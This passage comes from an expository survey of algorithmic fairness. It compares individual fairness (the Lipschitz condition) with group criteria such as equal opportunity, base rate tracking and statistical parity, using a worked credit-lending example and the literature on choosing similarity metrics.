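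The hostile lender fails equal opportunity if the favourable outcome is receiving a usable offer. Suppose that in both groups, half of the low-score cluster and 90% of the high-score cluster would repay. The ordinary lender makes everyone an offer, so its true positive rate is 100% in each group. The hostile lender's rates are 9 in 54 (17%) in S and 729 in 774 (94%) in T. But if the favourable outcome is seeing the better advertisement, the two lenders have identical rates and both fail. Equal opportunity therefore distinguishes the two lenders only if the hostile message counts as a different outcome from an ordinary offer on worse terms.

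Statistical parity would also rule out the hostile strategy, but it can leave the lender almost no way to account for credit risk. In the extreme case where all of S is in the low-score cluster, the lender must treat S like its neighbours from T and also, on average, like T as a whole. Dwork and colleagues point out that this leaves the lender few options except giving everyone the same chances.

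### Compressing and reversing scores

Fleisher (2021), in *What's fair about individual fairness*, argues that individual fairness is not enough, because a rule can treat similar people similarly and still make people worse off for no good reason. Two of his examples are rejecting everyone and shifting everyone's score by the same amount. Neither treats the groups differently. Rejecting everyone satisfies equal opportunity because the true positive rate is 0% in both groups, and a uniform shift leaves the gap between the groups' average scores unchanged.

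An individually fair score stays individually fair under any change that never moves two scores further apart. Räz looks for changes of this kind that harm one group more than another, and analyses two that alter the scores in a chosen interval from t to t′.

The first change compresses the interval from t to t′ by giving everyone in it the score t. People below the interval keep their scores, but everyone above it must drop by its full length, t′ − t. Otherwise, someone just above t′ would end up well ahead of someone just below it, although the two started almost level. Räz also allows the common score to be some t* inside the interval, in which case people above drop by t′ − t* and people below rise by t* − t.

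The second change reverses the order within the interval, so that a score of r becomes 2t − r. Someone at the top of the interval falls by twice its length, 2(t′ − t), and everyone above must fall by the same amount to stay close to that person. People below again keep their scores. The lender can then raise all scores equally to bring them back into the range from 0 to 1.

Räz proves that both changes can harm one group more. When the lender compresses an interval to t, a group's average score falls by the sum of two parts:

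- the average of r − t, counting people outside the interval as 0;
- t′ − t multiplied by the share of the group above the interval.

Suppose groups A and B have the same share of members above the interval, but A has at least as large a share as B at every score within it. The second part is then equal for both groups, and the first part is at least as large for A as for B. Reversal doubles both parts, so it doubles the difference between the groups' losses.

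Among good borrowers, the running example meets the requirement of equal shares above the interval, because half of them in each group score 0.9. A lender hostile to T can choose the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, since only T has applicants at 0.7. Suppose that, after the reversal, the lender adds 0.1 to every score and uses the results as approval chances.

| | Original | Compressed | Reversed, then raised by 0.1 |
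|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants at 0.9 (S and T) | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Applicants at 0.7 (T only) | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Applicants at 0.3 (S only) | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| **True positive rate, S** | **60%** | **40%** | **30%** |
| **True positive rate, T** | **80%** | **40%** | **10%** |

All three columns satisfy individual fairness. Compression lowers the figure for T's good borrowers by 40 points and for S's by only 20, but the two groups end up equal because T started ahead. Räz's result is about which group loses more, so compression breaks parity only when the groups start at or near parity. The reversal leaves T's good borrowers 20 points behind S's, which is the largest gap the earthmover distance allows under individual fairness in this example.

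The reversal would be easy to catch, because applicants with a 70% chance of repaying rank below those with a 30% chance. Compression is harder to detect, since it never ranks a weaker candidate above a stronger one. Räz notes that it can also arise innocently, when a developer rescales scores or sorts them into risk bands.

Both changes rely on differences between the groups. If two groups have the same distribution of scores, their earthmover distance under a metric based on scores is 0, and any change to the scores affects both equally. Räz accepts that individual fairness offers good protection when the groups have very similar scores and the lender is unwilling to harm the other group. If either condition fails, he thinks it may offer little. He concludes that where the groups differ, statistical parity has to be enforced as a separate requirement. The table supports the same conclusion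 for equal opportunity. Räz also proves that individual fairness can require almost nothing when the metric uses very many features, but that problem comes from the choice of metric.

### Base rate tracking

Some philosophers respond to the weakness of individual fairness by applying its central idea to groups instead. Benjamin Eva earlier proposed base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, splits this into two requirements, that the average scores differ by no more than the base rates do and that they differ by no less.

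The "no more" half has the same form as the Lipschitz condition, with groups in place of individuals:

difference between average scores ≤ difference between base rates.

Base rates now measure similarity, so two groups are alike to the extent that similar shares of their members would repay. Eva considers the "no less" half as important as the other half, though it has no counterpart in Dwork and colleagues' definition, which never requires a lender to treat different people differently. If women reoffend much less often than men, for example, it would be unfair to give both the same average risk score.

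Neither condition implies the other merely because they share a form. In the running example, the earthmover distance between S and T equals the difference between their base rates, 0.34, so by the theorem on bias every individually fair score satisfies the "no more" half of base rate tracking. The two quantities are equal because T's scores are at least as high as S's at every rank. If S's scores were higher at some ranks and T's at others, the earthmover distance would exceed the difference in base rates, and an individually fair score could violate base rate tracking.

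Base rate tracking does not close the gap in true positive rates. The original score averages 45% in S and 79% in T, exactly the base rates. Approving people with a probability equal to this score therefore satisfies individual fairness and base rate tracking, but it fails equal opportunity because the true positive rates are 20 percentage points apart.

Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, show that the conflict with equalized odds is general. Their version of equalized odds applies to scores. It requires people who would repay to have the same average score in every group, and likewise people who would default. If the score serves as the odds of a lottery, these averages are the true and false positive rates. Write F for the average score of people who would default, N for the average amount by which good borrowers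 fall short of a score of 1, and μ for the base rate. In any group,

average score − base rate = F − μ(F + N).

Base rate tracking requires the left-hand side to be the same in both groups, and equalized odds requires F and N to be the same. Both can hold only if the base rates μ are equal, or if F + N is 0, which means every prediction is perfect. Calibration by group implies base rate tracking, because the average of a calibrated score is the base rate. The result therefore strengthens the older impossibility theorem, which assumed calibration.

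This result does not rule out equal opportunity alone, because equal opportunity fixes N but not F. With the base rates of the running example, good borrowers could have an average score of 0.8 in both groups while defaulters averaged 0.16 in S and 0.74 in T. Each group's average score would still equal its base rate. Reaching those figures in S would require a more informative score than the lender has.

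Eva concludes that group criteria are at least as good as individual fairness at detecting bias, and tests this on the six abuses that Dwork and colleagues listed. Base rate tracking alone misses two of them. It misses the self-fulfilling prophecy because a lender can swap the scores of a well-qualified and a poorly qualified member of S without changing the group's average. It has the same difficulty with reverse tokenism, where a bank rejects one excellent applicant from outside S to appear even-handed. Eva replies that other group criteria would catch realistic versions of both. For example, checking for equal error rates would reveal many swaps between qualified and unqualified people.

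This reply works only for swaps between people with different labels. Suppose two people in S would both repay, and their scores of 0.9 and 0.3 are swapped. Base rate tracking, calibration and equal error rates are all oblivious criteria, so no combination of them can detect the swap. The Lipschitz condition can, provided that the metric places the person whose score fell to 0.3 near others who still score 0.9.

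Eva answers that this advantage means little without a principled way to choose the metric. Anyone with the data can calculate a group's base rates and error rates, but a single person has no such statistics, so a judgement of similarity needs another basis. Eva sees no fundamental obstacle to a better individual criterion but does not know what one would look like. The case for preferring group criteria therefore depends less on how well they detect unfairness than on how hard it is to justify any particular measure of similarity.

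## Who decides which people are similar, and whether the conflict is one of principle

Almost every calculation so far has used the difference between two applicants' scores as the distance between them. A different metric can reverse the verdict on the same decision, so it matters a great deal who chooses the metric and on what grounds.

### One pair under three metrics

Suppose an applicant from S scores 0.3 and one from T scores 0.7. On raw scores they are 0.4 apart, so the lender may give one of them a chance of a loan up to 40 percentage points higher than the other's.

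A second metric compares people by their rank within their own group, which is the share of the group with a lower score. Nobody in S scores below 0.3 and nobody in T scores below 0.7, so both applicants have rank 0. The metric treats them as alike, so any difference in their chances violates the Lipschitz condition.

For a third metric, suppose a regulator finds that people in S score lower partly because few banks serve their neighbourhoods, so they have less chance to build a credit record. The regulator adds 0.3 to every score in S before comparing people. The applicant from S now has an adjusted score of 0.6, only 0.1 away from the score of the applicant from T.

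| Metric | Largest gap allowed between S at 0.3 and T at 0.7 | Largest gap allowed between S at 0.9 and T at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 40 points | 0 |
| Rank within group | 0 | 19 points |
| Score plus 0.3 for S | 10 points | 30 points |

Under the cut-off of 0.5, the applicant from S is refused and the one from T is approved, which breaks the condition under all three metrics. If each applicant's chance of approval equals their score, the pair's chances are 30% and 70%, which satisfies the condition only when the metric is the raw score. Giving both applicants the same chance satisfies it under all three metrics. An applicant from T who objects to having the same chance as someone with a much weaker record therefore cannot appeal to individual fairness, whatever the metric.

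The second and third metrics also weaken the protection of applicants who score 0.9, since those from S and those from T no longer count as alike. The distance between two people is the same in both directions, so the adjustment meant to help S also permits a lender to give S's top scorers a chance of a loan 30 percentage points lower than T's.

Mendez and Kampik (2026), in *The AR Fairness Metamodel*, define individual fairness as similar outcomes for people with similar non-protected attributes. That definition rules out both of these metrics because they use group membership. Dwork and colleagues deliberately left open the possibility of a metric that uses it.

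### A metric agreed in public

Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to reflect which people are truly alike for the task. Where nobody knows this, they would accept the best approximation society can agree on, and they cited the political philosopher John Rawls as a precedent. They expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. They also allowed for deliberate adjustments. Some American colleges, for example, add points to disadvantaged students' scores on the SAT, a standard admissions test, much as the regulator above adds 0.3.

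Dwork and colleagues suggest building a metric by starting with people outside the protected group, where machine learning can help. Experts in the field would then match each member of the protected group to a comparable outsider. In the running example, they would have to decide whether an applicant from S who scores 0.3 belongs beside T's applicants at 0.7 or far below them. The procedure organises this judgement but does not help the experts make it. Dwork and colleagues did not construct such a metric, and they count justifying the assumption that one is available among the hardest parts of their framework.

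### Questions put to human judges

People who cannot define fairness may still recognise it in a particular case. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) uses this idea to build a metric from the answers of a fair-minded judge. The judge can fairly easily say whether Ann is more like Ben or more like Carol, but it is hard to say how far apart Ann and Ben are on a scale from 0 to 1, and staying consistent may get harder as the questions accumulate. The method therefore relies mostly on questions of the first kind.

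It relies on the fact that underestimating a distance is safe. If the metric places two people too close together, the lender must treat them more alike than necessary, but it cannot break the true condition. To get such an underestimate, Ilvento picks one person r as a reference point and sets

d_r(x, y) = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

By the triangle inequality, this never exceeds the true distance between x and y. Easy answers are enough to sort everyone by distance from r, and a few hard ones are then enough to put numbers on the sorted list. For the 440 applicants, a standard sorting method needs at most about 3,500 easy answers, while a full table of distances would need 96,580 hard ones.

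Using a single reference person can lose a lot of information. Suppose the true metric is the difference in raw scores and r scores 0.7. An applicant who scores 0.9 is 0.2 from r, and one who scores 0.3 is 0.4 from r, so the method places them 0.2 apart when the true distance is 0.6. Ilvento therefore uses several reference people and keeps the largest estimate for each pair.

These results are theorems about an idealised judge. The main ones assume that all judges agree, never change their minds, answer consistently and have no explicit biases. A relaxed version lets the judge give slightly inaccurate numbers and call some comparisons too close to decide, but it still assumes that the answers reflect one true metric.

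Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, ask people to judge pairs of individuals instead of using a metric. For each pair, people choose one of four answers: the two must be treated the same, the first must be treated at least as well as the second, the second must be treated at least as well as the first, or there is no constraint. A learning program then looks for the most accurate randomised classifier that keeps violations below a chosen level, giving more weight to constraints that more people support.

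By answering questions about order, judges can state requirements that no metric can express. A judge who says that an applicant at 0.9 must do at least as well as one at 0.3 rules out the lottery that favours likely defaulters, even though that lottery satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

Jung and colleagues tried the method on 43 undergraduates, who each judged 50 pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data. The students' ideas of fairness varied widely, and so did the accuracy a classifier lost by respecting them. Most of the conflict with accuracy came from a small fraction of the constraints. The method can record this disagreement, but someone still has to decide whose answers count.

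In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) measured the disagreement, again with COMPAS. Ten annotators per group judged the similarity of 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants, without seeing the defendants' race. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the annotators' agreement was 0.55 for the Black pairs and 0.51 for the white pairs. Another 60 people, half of them Black and half white, judged how large a gap in risk scores is acceptable between similar defendants. The median tolerance was 0.039 among Black respondents and 0.063 among white respondents, though a second way of calculating tolerance left open whether the two groups really differ.

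A developer can also easily meet such a tolerance. Shah shrank every score's distance from 0.5 to a tenth of its original size, which removed all observed violations. Every decision at a threshold of 0.5 stayed the same, so accuracy stayed at 68%, but the scores became less informative about risk. A tolerance for gaps in scores therefore may not constrain the decisions people receive.

Leaving the choice of standard open has a drawback too. In one of Shah's examples, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One standard requires the first two to be within 1/6 of each other, and likewise the last two. A rival standard requires only the middle two to be that close. A developer can meet either standard without moving any score by more than 1/12, but meeting both means moving some scores by 1/4.

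Shah also notes that rules comparing people only within their own community would allow everyone in one group to score 0 and everyone in the other to score 1. Judges therefore have to compare people across groups, and the dispute over the pair at 0.3 and 0.7 is about such a comparison.

### Metrics learned from data

*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) presents two methods for learning a similarity metric from examples. One uses groups of people already known to be comparable, and the other uses pairs marked as similar or dissimilar. Features that vary widely among comparable people should count for little in the metric. Training with the learned metrics improved fairness on three tasks prone to gender or racial bias.

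Wang, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, studied how to learn a metric from ratings of one person at a time. People find it easier to compare individuals than to rate them separately, but organisations may already hold ratings from past decisions.

A metric learned from data reflects the judgements of whoever supplied the examples, including mistaken ones. If loan officers used to rate applicants from S too low, a metric learned from those ratings will place those applicants too far from similar applicants in T.

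*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) still calls the lack of a metric a long-standing barrier. Its method learns from the same easy comparisons as Ilvento's, but uses a standard statistical model in which each answer is partly random. The paper includes proofs of how well the learned metric performs. The model allows for random mistakes by the judges, but not for a bias they all share.

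*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) describes a test for a single disputed feature, such as race. Crowdworkers see pairs of defendants who are very similar on a given set of features but have very different risk scores, and say whether the difference is fair. If a metric that includes race matches their answers significantly worse than one without it, the test excludes race from the metric. This makes the standard public opinion, which can itself be unjust about race.

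### Real qualities and recorded features

All these methods compare people using recorded information about them. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the construct space, which contains the qualities that ought to matter, from the observed space, which contains the features used as proxies for them. A college might care about intelligence and perseverance, which it cannot observe directly, so it uses features such as an IQ score or answers to a questionnaire about perseverance. Under their definition of fairness, people who are close in the construct space must receive similar outcomes.

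Since nobody can see the construct space, any guarantee of fairness needs an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues name two:

- "What you see is what you get" holds that distances between people's records match the distances between their real qualities, up to a small error. A rule that treats people with similar records similarly is then fair to people who really are similar.
- "We're all equal" holds that the groups have almost the same distribution of real qualities, so the earthmover distance between them in the construct space is close to 0. A rule that gives the groups equal outcomes is then non-discriminatory.

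If the groups really do differ, equalising outcomes discriminates against the group that performs better, and some of its members lose out to less able people.

"We're all equal" can also be a moral stance. Someone may accept that the groups differ but attribute the difference to circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. They may then conclude that a decision-maker should act as if the groups were equal.

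The running example separates the factual claim from the moral one. The score is calibrated in both groups, so an advocate for S cannot say that it mismeasures repayment. The advocate has to argue that the repayment records are distorted, or that S's higher default rate comes from circumstances that should not count against its members.

Distorted records undermine equal opportunity as well. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) describes two groups that reoffend equally often, one of which the police arrest far more for the same crimes. The group arrested less then has more undetected offenders recorded as law-abiding. Equalizing true positive rates would mean comparing everyone recorded as law-abiding in that group with a set from the other group that contains fewer offenders. Equal opportunity therefore also needs a "what you see is what you get" assumption,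 namely that the recorded label is accurate.

### Binns's case that the principles agree

Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of criteria do not rest on conflicting principles. The argument runs as follows:

1. The usual basis for individual fairness is consistency, the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. The usual basis for group fairness is egalitarianism, which in one prominent form holds that nobody should be worse off through bad luck.
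2. Consistency does not specify which likenesses count. Two applicants from different groups are alike only if one ignores their group, and consistency gives no reason to ignore it.
3. Egalitarianism can supply the reason, and a metric can express it. If two students have the same exam result but one took the exam in a second language, the metric can treat that student as the more qualified.
4. Each belief about why groups differ therefore has an individual criterion and a group criterion to match.

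| Assumed cause of the difference | Individual criterion | Group criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Unadjusted metric | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Metric adjusted by group | Statistical parity |

On this view, criteria conflict when they come from different rows. An unadjusted metric conflicts with statistical parity, and an adjusted metric conflicts just as much with equal calibration. Binns links the rows to Friedler and colleagues' two assumptions. It may be impossible to tell from the data which row is right, as Hardt and colleagues show with two statistically identical scenarios.

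Binns imagines a bank whose records show women repaying less often than men. The bank finds that its clerks gave men more time to pay, and that more women were single parents with unpredictable expenses. If it considers these causes unjust, it can reweight its historical data to satisfy a group fairness criterion, or adjust women's features in a similarity metric. Either way, a man may complain that he lost a loan to a woman with a weaker record. Individual fairness was supposed to prevent such complaints, but it doesn't once the bank adjusts the metric to account for injustice.

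A supporter of individual fairness might appeal instead to individual justice, the idea that people deserve to be judged on their own circumstances, not by generalisation. Binns replies that an individually fair model also generalises, because it gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features.

### Fixed assumptions, different verdicts

The fourth step is the most open to doubt, and we can test it with the running example. Suppose everyone agrees that the records are accurate and that the groups differ only because of personal choices, so that the first row of the table applies. Approving each applicant with a probability equal to their score meets both criteria in that row, yet the true positive rates are still 60% in S and 80% in T. Good borrowers in S can therefore complain about their lower approval rate without disputing either assumption.

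Binns could answer that equal error rates belong in the second row, since Binns's paper lists them among the measures that a belief in unjust structures might justify. But Hardt and colleagues defend equal opportunity on the ground that the lender should bear the cost of predicting badly. That defence does not depend on a belief in unjust structures, because a person can accept it and also think that every difference in repayment reflects choice.

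Now suppose everyone agrees that unjust structures caused the difference and accepts the regulator's addition of 0.3 to scores in S. Approving each person with a probability equal to their adjusted score minus 0.2 is then individually fair under the adjusted metric.

| | Chance at 0.9 | Chance at the lower score | Approval rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 100% | 40% | 55% | 70% |
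| T | 70% | 50% | 59% | 60% |

T has the higher approval rate and S the higher true positive rate. Raising the adjustment to about 0.34, and lowering all chances slightly so that none exceeds 100%, would equalise the approval rates but widen the gap in true positive rates from 10 points to about 14. People who agree about the cause of inequality can still disagree about whether the lender should equalise outcomes for all applicants or only for those who would repay.

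Binns's broader claim can survive these cases if the question of who should bear the burden of uncertainty is treated as a further, unstated moral assumption. But the claim is then much weaker, because people who agree on the facts, the causes of inequality and the metric may still have to choose between the criteria.

### Fleisher's objections

In *What's fair about individual fairness*, Fleisher accepts individual fairness as a useful test but denies that it defines fairness. The simplest objection is that passing the test is not sufficient for fairness, since a college that rejects every applicant passes.

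A defender of individual fairness might say that treating everyone equally badly is unjust but not unfair. Jung and colleagues recount that after protests at Columbia University in the 1960s, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser reportedly said the police had treated him unjustly by hitting him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they were doing the same to everyone else. Fleisher finds this distinction unconvincing. A rejected applicant who calls a college unfair seems to be using the word correctly, and a notion of fairness that permits plainly wrong decisions would do less to make machine learning ethical.

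Another objection is that even if the human judges have no explicit biases, as Ilvento assumes, they can still have biases they are unaware of. Asking more judges averages out random errors but not shared ones. If most judges underrate applicants from S, a larger panel will only estimate the wrong metric more precisely. Fleisher recommends adding group criteria, which can reveal a bias that shows only in the aggregate.

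Fleisher also argues that the metric contains moral judgements that individual fairness cannot supply. Two colleges might both want students who will succeed. One learns from its records to prefer white applicants, who succeed partly because of racism in the college and the job market. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to offset bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each college's decisions satisfy the Lipschitz condition under some metric. Calling one policy fair and the other unfair requires a prior view of when race may count, so using the condition to define fairness would be circular.

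The best reply drops the claim that individual fairness defines fairness. A metric can encode moral judgements made elsewhere, and the Lipschitz condition can then apply them consistently to thousands of applicants. Fleisher considers this promising where a coherent metric exists, but doubts that one always does, because some values are incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured on a common scale.

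Suppose an admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. The two have equal grades and test scores. Claire then retakes the SAT and gains 20 points, and the committee still cannot choose. If distance from an ideal applicant measures merit, Bridget must be as far from the ideal as Claire was before the retake and as far as Claire is after it. No set of distances can meet both requirements, because the retake brought Claire closer to the ideal.

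Fleisher suggests that a partial ranking might replace the metric, though it would not record how large the differences are. A defender can also question the assumption that indecision means equal distance. A similarity metric need not rank people by merit, so it could place Bridget and Claire a moderate distance apart, and Claire very close to her earlier self, without implying that either woman is better. But someone would still have to put a number on the difference between charity work and science prizes.

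### When everyone is different

Räz shows that the Lipschitz condition can fail to rule anything out if the metric separates people too finely. Suppose the lender records each applicant's fingerprints or DNA, and the metric sets the distance between any two different people at 1. Two applicants' chances can never differ by more than 1, so every rule satisfies the condition. The lender could refuse everyone in S who scores 0.9, approve everyone in T with the same score, and still be individually fair. A metric that sets every distance at 0 allows only rules that give everyone the same chance.

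Räz considers a version of individual fairness that requires a predictor to treat people identically only if they have exactly the same true chance of repaying. With many detailed features, even if none is as unique as a fingerprint, hardly any two people have exactly the same chance, so the requirement rarely applies.

Räz uses this result to argue against Binns's claim that individual fairness always generalises. If the features are rich enough, every person can count as unique under the criterion, but it then places no limit on what the lender may do.

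A defender can reply that the metric can measure degrees of similarity. If it gives fingerprints no weight and turns small differences in risk into small distances, the condition still constrains the lender's decisions, however many features the lender records. Räz agrees that the outcome depends on how much weight the metric gives to features that single people out. But choosing those weights again requires the prior moral judgements that Fleisher describes.

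Under Räz's own ideal, Leibniz fairness, designers would set each person's chances directly, without a metric, after weighing merit, group membership and individual circumstances. This leaves no room for manipulation, but it provides no formal way to test an existing rule, and each new applicant could force the designers to reconsider everyone else's chances.

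## When both can hold, and what it costs

Once a regulator has chosen a metric, simple calculations show whether a lender can satisfy both criteria. Giving everyone the same chance of a loan always satisfies both, so the practical question is how much better a lender can do.

### Solving the running example

If the metric is again the difference between scores, applicants with the same score are at distance 0, so individual fairness requires that they have the same chance. Let a, b and c be the chances at scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. The true positive rate is then (a + c)/2 in S and (a + b)/2 in T.

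Equal opportunity therefore requires b = c. An applicant from T who scores 0.7 must have the same chance of approval as an applicant from S who scores 0.3, although the first is more than twice as likely to repay. The Lipschitz condition also requires that a and b differ by at most 0.2.

With the same gains and losses as before, the lender expects to earn 10,500a + 2,250b − 15,750c. If b = c and a = b + 0.2, this comes to 2,100 − 3,000b, which is highest when b is 0. The most profitable rule that satisfies both criteria gives applicants at 0.9 a 20% chance of a loan and refuses everyone else.

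| Requirement | Chance at 0.9 | Chance at 0.7 | Chance at 0.3 | True positive rate, S | True positive rate, T | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 12,750 |
| Equal opportunity | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 10,500 |
| Individual fairness | 60% | 40% | 0% | 30% | 50% | 7,200 |
| Individual fairness and equal opportunity | 20% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 2,100 |
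| Individual fairness and statistical parity | 20% | 0% | 5% | 12.5% | 10% | 1,313 |
| Individual fairness and equalized odds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Meeting both criteria costs the lender about 84% of its unconstrained earnings. It also hurts good borrowers, because the lender equalises the two groups' approval rates by lowering both. In S, a good borrower's chance of a loan falls from 30% under individual fairness alone to 10% when the lender must also satisfy equal opportunity.

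The lender could lend more and still satisfy both criteria. With chances of 90%, 70% and 70%, for example, the true positive rate is 80% in each group and the lender breaks even. A regulator that wanted the criteria to help borrowers would also have to require a minimum true positive rate.

Equalized odds leaves only constant rules. Since b = c, each group's false positive rate is a weighted average of a and b. Applicants at 0.9 make up about 5% of the defaulters in S and 21% of those in T, so the two rates can be equal only if a = b. Approving everyone loses 3,000, so the lender's best choice is to refuse everyone.

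Most of the cost of combining individual fairness with equal opportunity comes from the limit on how steeply the chance of a loan may fall with the score. The cut-off of 0.8 satisfies equal opportunity and treats equal scorers alike in both groups. It breaks the Lipschitz condition only because the chance drops from 100% to 0% between scores less than 1 apart. If the regulator multiplied every distance by five, that cut-off would satisfy both criteria and the lender would earn 10,500.

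### How much room there is in other populations

That solution works only if nobody in S scores 0.7. Suppose again that ten new applicants from S score 0.7 and that seven of them would repay. Equal opportunity then requires c = (a + 17b)/18, so if a is greater than b, applicants at 0.3 must have a slightly better chance than those at 0.7. The lender's best rule that satisfies both criteria is a = 20%, b = 0% and c = 1.1%. If the lender refuses to favour lower scores over higher ones, it can satisfy both criteria only by giving everyone the same chance.

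In general, we can rank the good borrowers in each group by score and pair them off, highest with highest. If the partner from T always scores at least as high as the partner from S, and the rule never favours a lower score, then the partner from T always has at least as good a chance of a loan. The two groups' average chances of a loan can then be equal only if both partners in every pair have the same chance, so the rule must ignore any difference between partners' scores.

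Individual fairness and equal opportunity are easier to satisfy together when neither group's good borrowers score higher at every rank. Suppose half of S's good borrowers score 0.9 and half score 0.3, while all of T's good borrowers score 0.6. Approving people with a probability equal to their score is individually fair and gives both groups a true positive rate of 60%. If the good borrowers in the two groups have identical score distributions, every individually fair rule satisfies equal opportunity, so requiring equal opportunity as well costs the lender nothing extra.

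A lender can also recover some of the cost if the regulator accepts approximate equality. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* proposes minimising a weighted sum of errors while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance of each other. The false negative rate is 100% minus the true positive rate, so the gap between groups is the same size for both rates. In the running example, an individually fair lender earns 255 more for each percentage point of tolerance. With a tolerance of five points, it can offer chances of 30%, 10% and 0% and earn 3,375.

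### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues faced the same problem with statistical parity, which can leave an individually fair lender with few options except constant rules. They proposed a compromise called "fair affirmative action", which keeps parity and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group but relaxes it between groups. They argue that this relaxation suits preferential treatment, which inherently treats members of S and T differently. Relaxing the condition also makes sense if distances between groups are less reliable than distances within them.

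The method has three steps:

1. Give each person x in S a lottery over the members of T. Taken together, the lotteries must cover T evenly, up to a small error ε. Similar members of S must have similar lotteries. Among the lotteries that meet these conditions, choose those with the smallest average distance between x and the person drawn.
2. Find the lender's best individually fair rule for T alone. In this step, the loss from a decision about a member of T includes the losses on the members of S matched to that person.
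3. To decide on x, draw a person y from x's lottery and treat x as the rule treats y.

Parity follows because a random member of S ends up with the treatment of a random member of T. Similar members of S have similar lotteries, so their chances are similar too. Between the groups, only an average guarantee remains. If M is the finished rule, then

average over x in S of max over y in T of [D(M(x), M(y)) − d(x, y)] ≤ average distance moved.

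The bracket is the amount by which the difference in treatment exceeds what the metric allows. The bound holds because x receives the average treatment of the people z in x's lottery, and the rule for T keeps each z's treatment within d(z, y) of y's. By the triangle inequality, d(z, y) is at most d(x, z) + d(x, y), and the average of d(x, z) over the lottery is the distance moved.

In the extreme version of the advertiser's problem, all 100 members of S have low scores, while T has 90 members with low scores and 810 with high ones. Suppose low and high scorers are at distance 1 from each other, and the lender shows the better advertisement only to T's high scorers. Each member of S is treated like a randomly drawn member of T, and so has a 90% chance of seeing it. The 90 low scorers in T have no chance, though they are at distance 0 from everyone in S. The average violation is 0.9, exactly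 the bound. The lender can now distinguish high scorers from low scorers within T, but it treats T's low scorers far worse than equally creditworthy members of S.

The company can also leave its own losses on S out of the second step. Dwork and colleagues suggest this for a company that knows little about S, or one with a special legal status because of past discrimination. In the running example this would be expensive, because the lender profits from every applicant in T and so would approve all of them, and therefore everyone in S too.

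### Adapting the method to equal opportunity

An adaptation that is not in Dwork and colleagues' paper achieves equal opportunity by matching only the people who would repay. The lotteries must turn the score distribution of S's good borrowers into that of T's good borrowers. Good borrowers from S then have the same average chance of a loan as good borrowers from T. Defaulters go through the same lottery as good borrowers with the same score, because the lender cannot tell the two apart in advance.

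In the running example, the shortest matching pairs S's applicants at 0.9 with T's at 0.9, and S's applicants at 0.3 with T's at 0.7. But the two groups in S would then face lotteries with no outcome in common. Those lotteries would differ by 1, while the groups' scores differ by only 0.6. The lender must therefore randomize the matching. Applicants in S who score 0.9 draw a partner at 0.9 with probability 80% and one at 0.7 with probability 20%. For those who score 0.3, the probabilities are 20% and 80%. This raises the average distance between matched scores from 0.2 to 0.24.

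Suppose the lender approves applicants in T with a probability equal to their score. Applicants in S who score 0.9 then have a 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86 chance of approval, and those who score 0.3 have a 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74 chance.

| Group | Score | Chance of approval | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.9 | 86% | 80% |
| S | 0.3 | 74% | 80% |
| T | 0.9 | 90% | 80% |
| T | 0.7 | 70% | 80% |

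Both groups have a true positive rate of 80%, and applicants who score 0.9 differ by only four percentage points between groups. No other pair breaks the Lipschitz condition.

Yet the lender would do better without the matching. The rule found earlier, with chances of 90%, 70% and 70%, treats T the same way, gives S a true positive rate of 80%, and satisfies the Lipschitz condition for everyone. It breaks even, while the matched rule loses 840. The matched rule does worse because the lender fixes the lotteries before choosing a rule for T. The lotteries must therefore keep the approval chances of S's members similar under any rule for T, including one that approves everyone at 0.9 and nobody at 0.7. Even with the most profitable rule for T, the lender earns 1,260 with matching, compared with 2,100 under the best rule that satisfies both criteria exactly.

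The adaptation is useful where the exact approach fails. If all of S's good borrowers scored 0.3 and T's were split between 0.3 and 0.9, individual fairness and equal opportunity would together require the lender to give applicants at both scores the same chance of a loan. Matching would still let the lender distinguish between the two scores in T, but T's low scorers would be worse off.

A simpler alternative is to drop the Lipschitz condition between groups and skip the matching. In the running example, the lender could give S's applicants chances of 60% at a score of 0.9 and 0% at 0.3, and T's applicants 40% at 0.9 and 20% at 0.7. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 30% and the lender earns 5,700, but an applicant who scores 0.9 has a chance 20 percentage points higher in S than in T. Dwork and colleagues considered the equivalent approach for parity and preferred matching, because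 it follows the distances between groups more closely and guards against a lender that deliberately selects the wrong members of S. They also mention adjusting the metric until the groups are close together.

### When the best parity rule is individually fair

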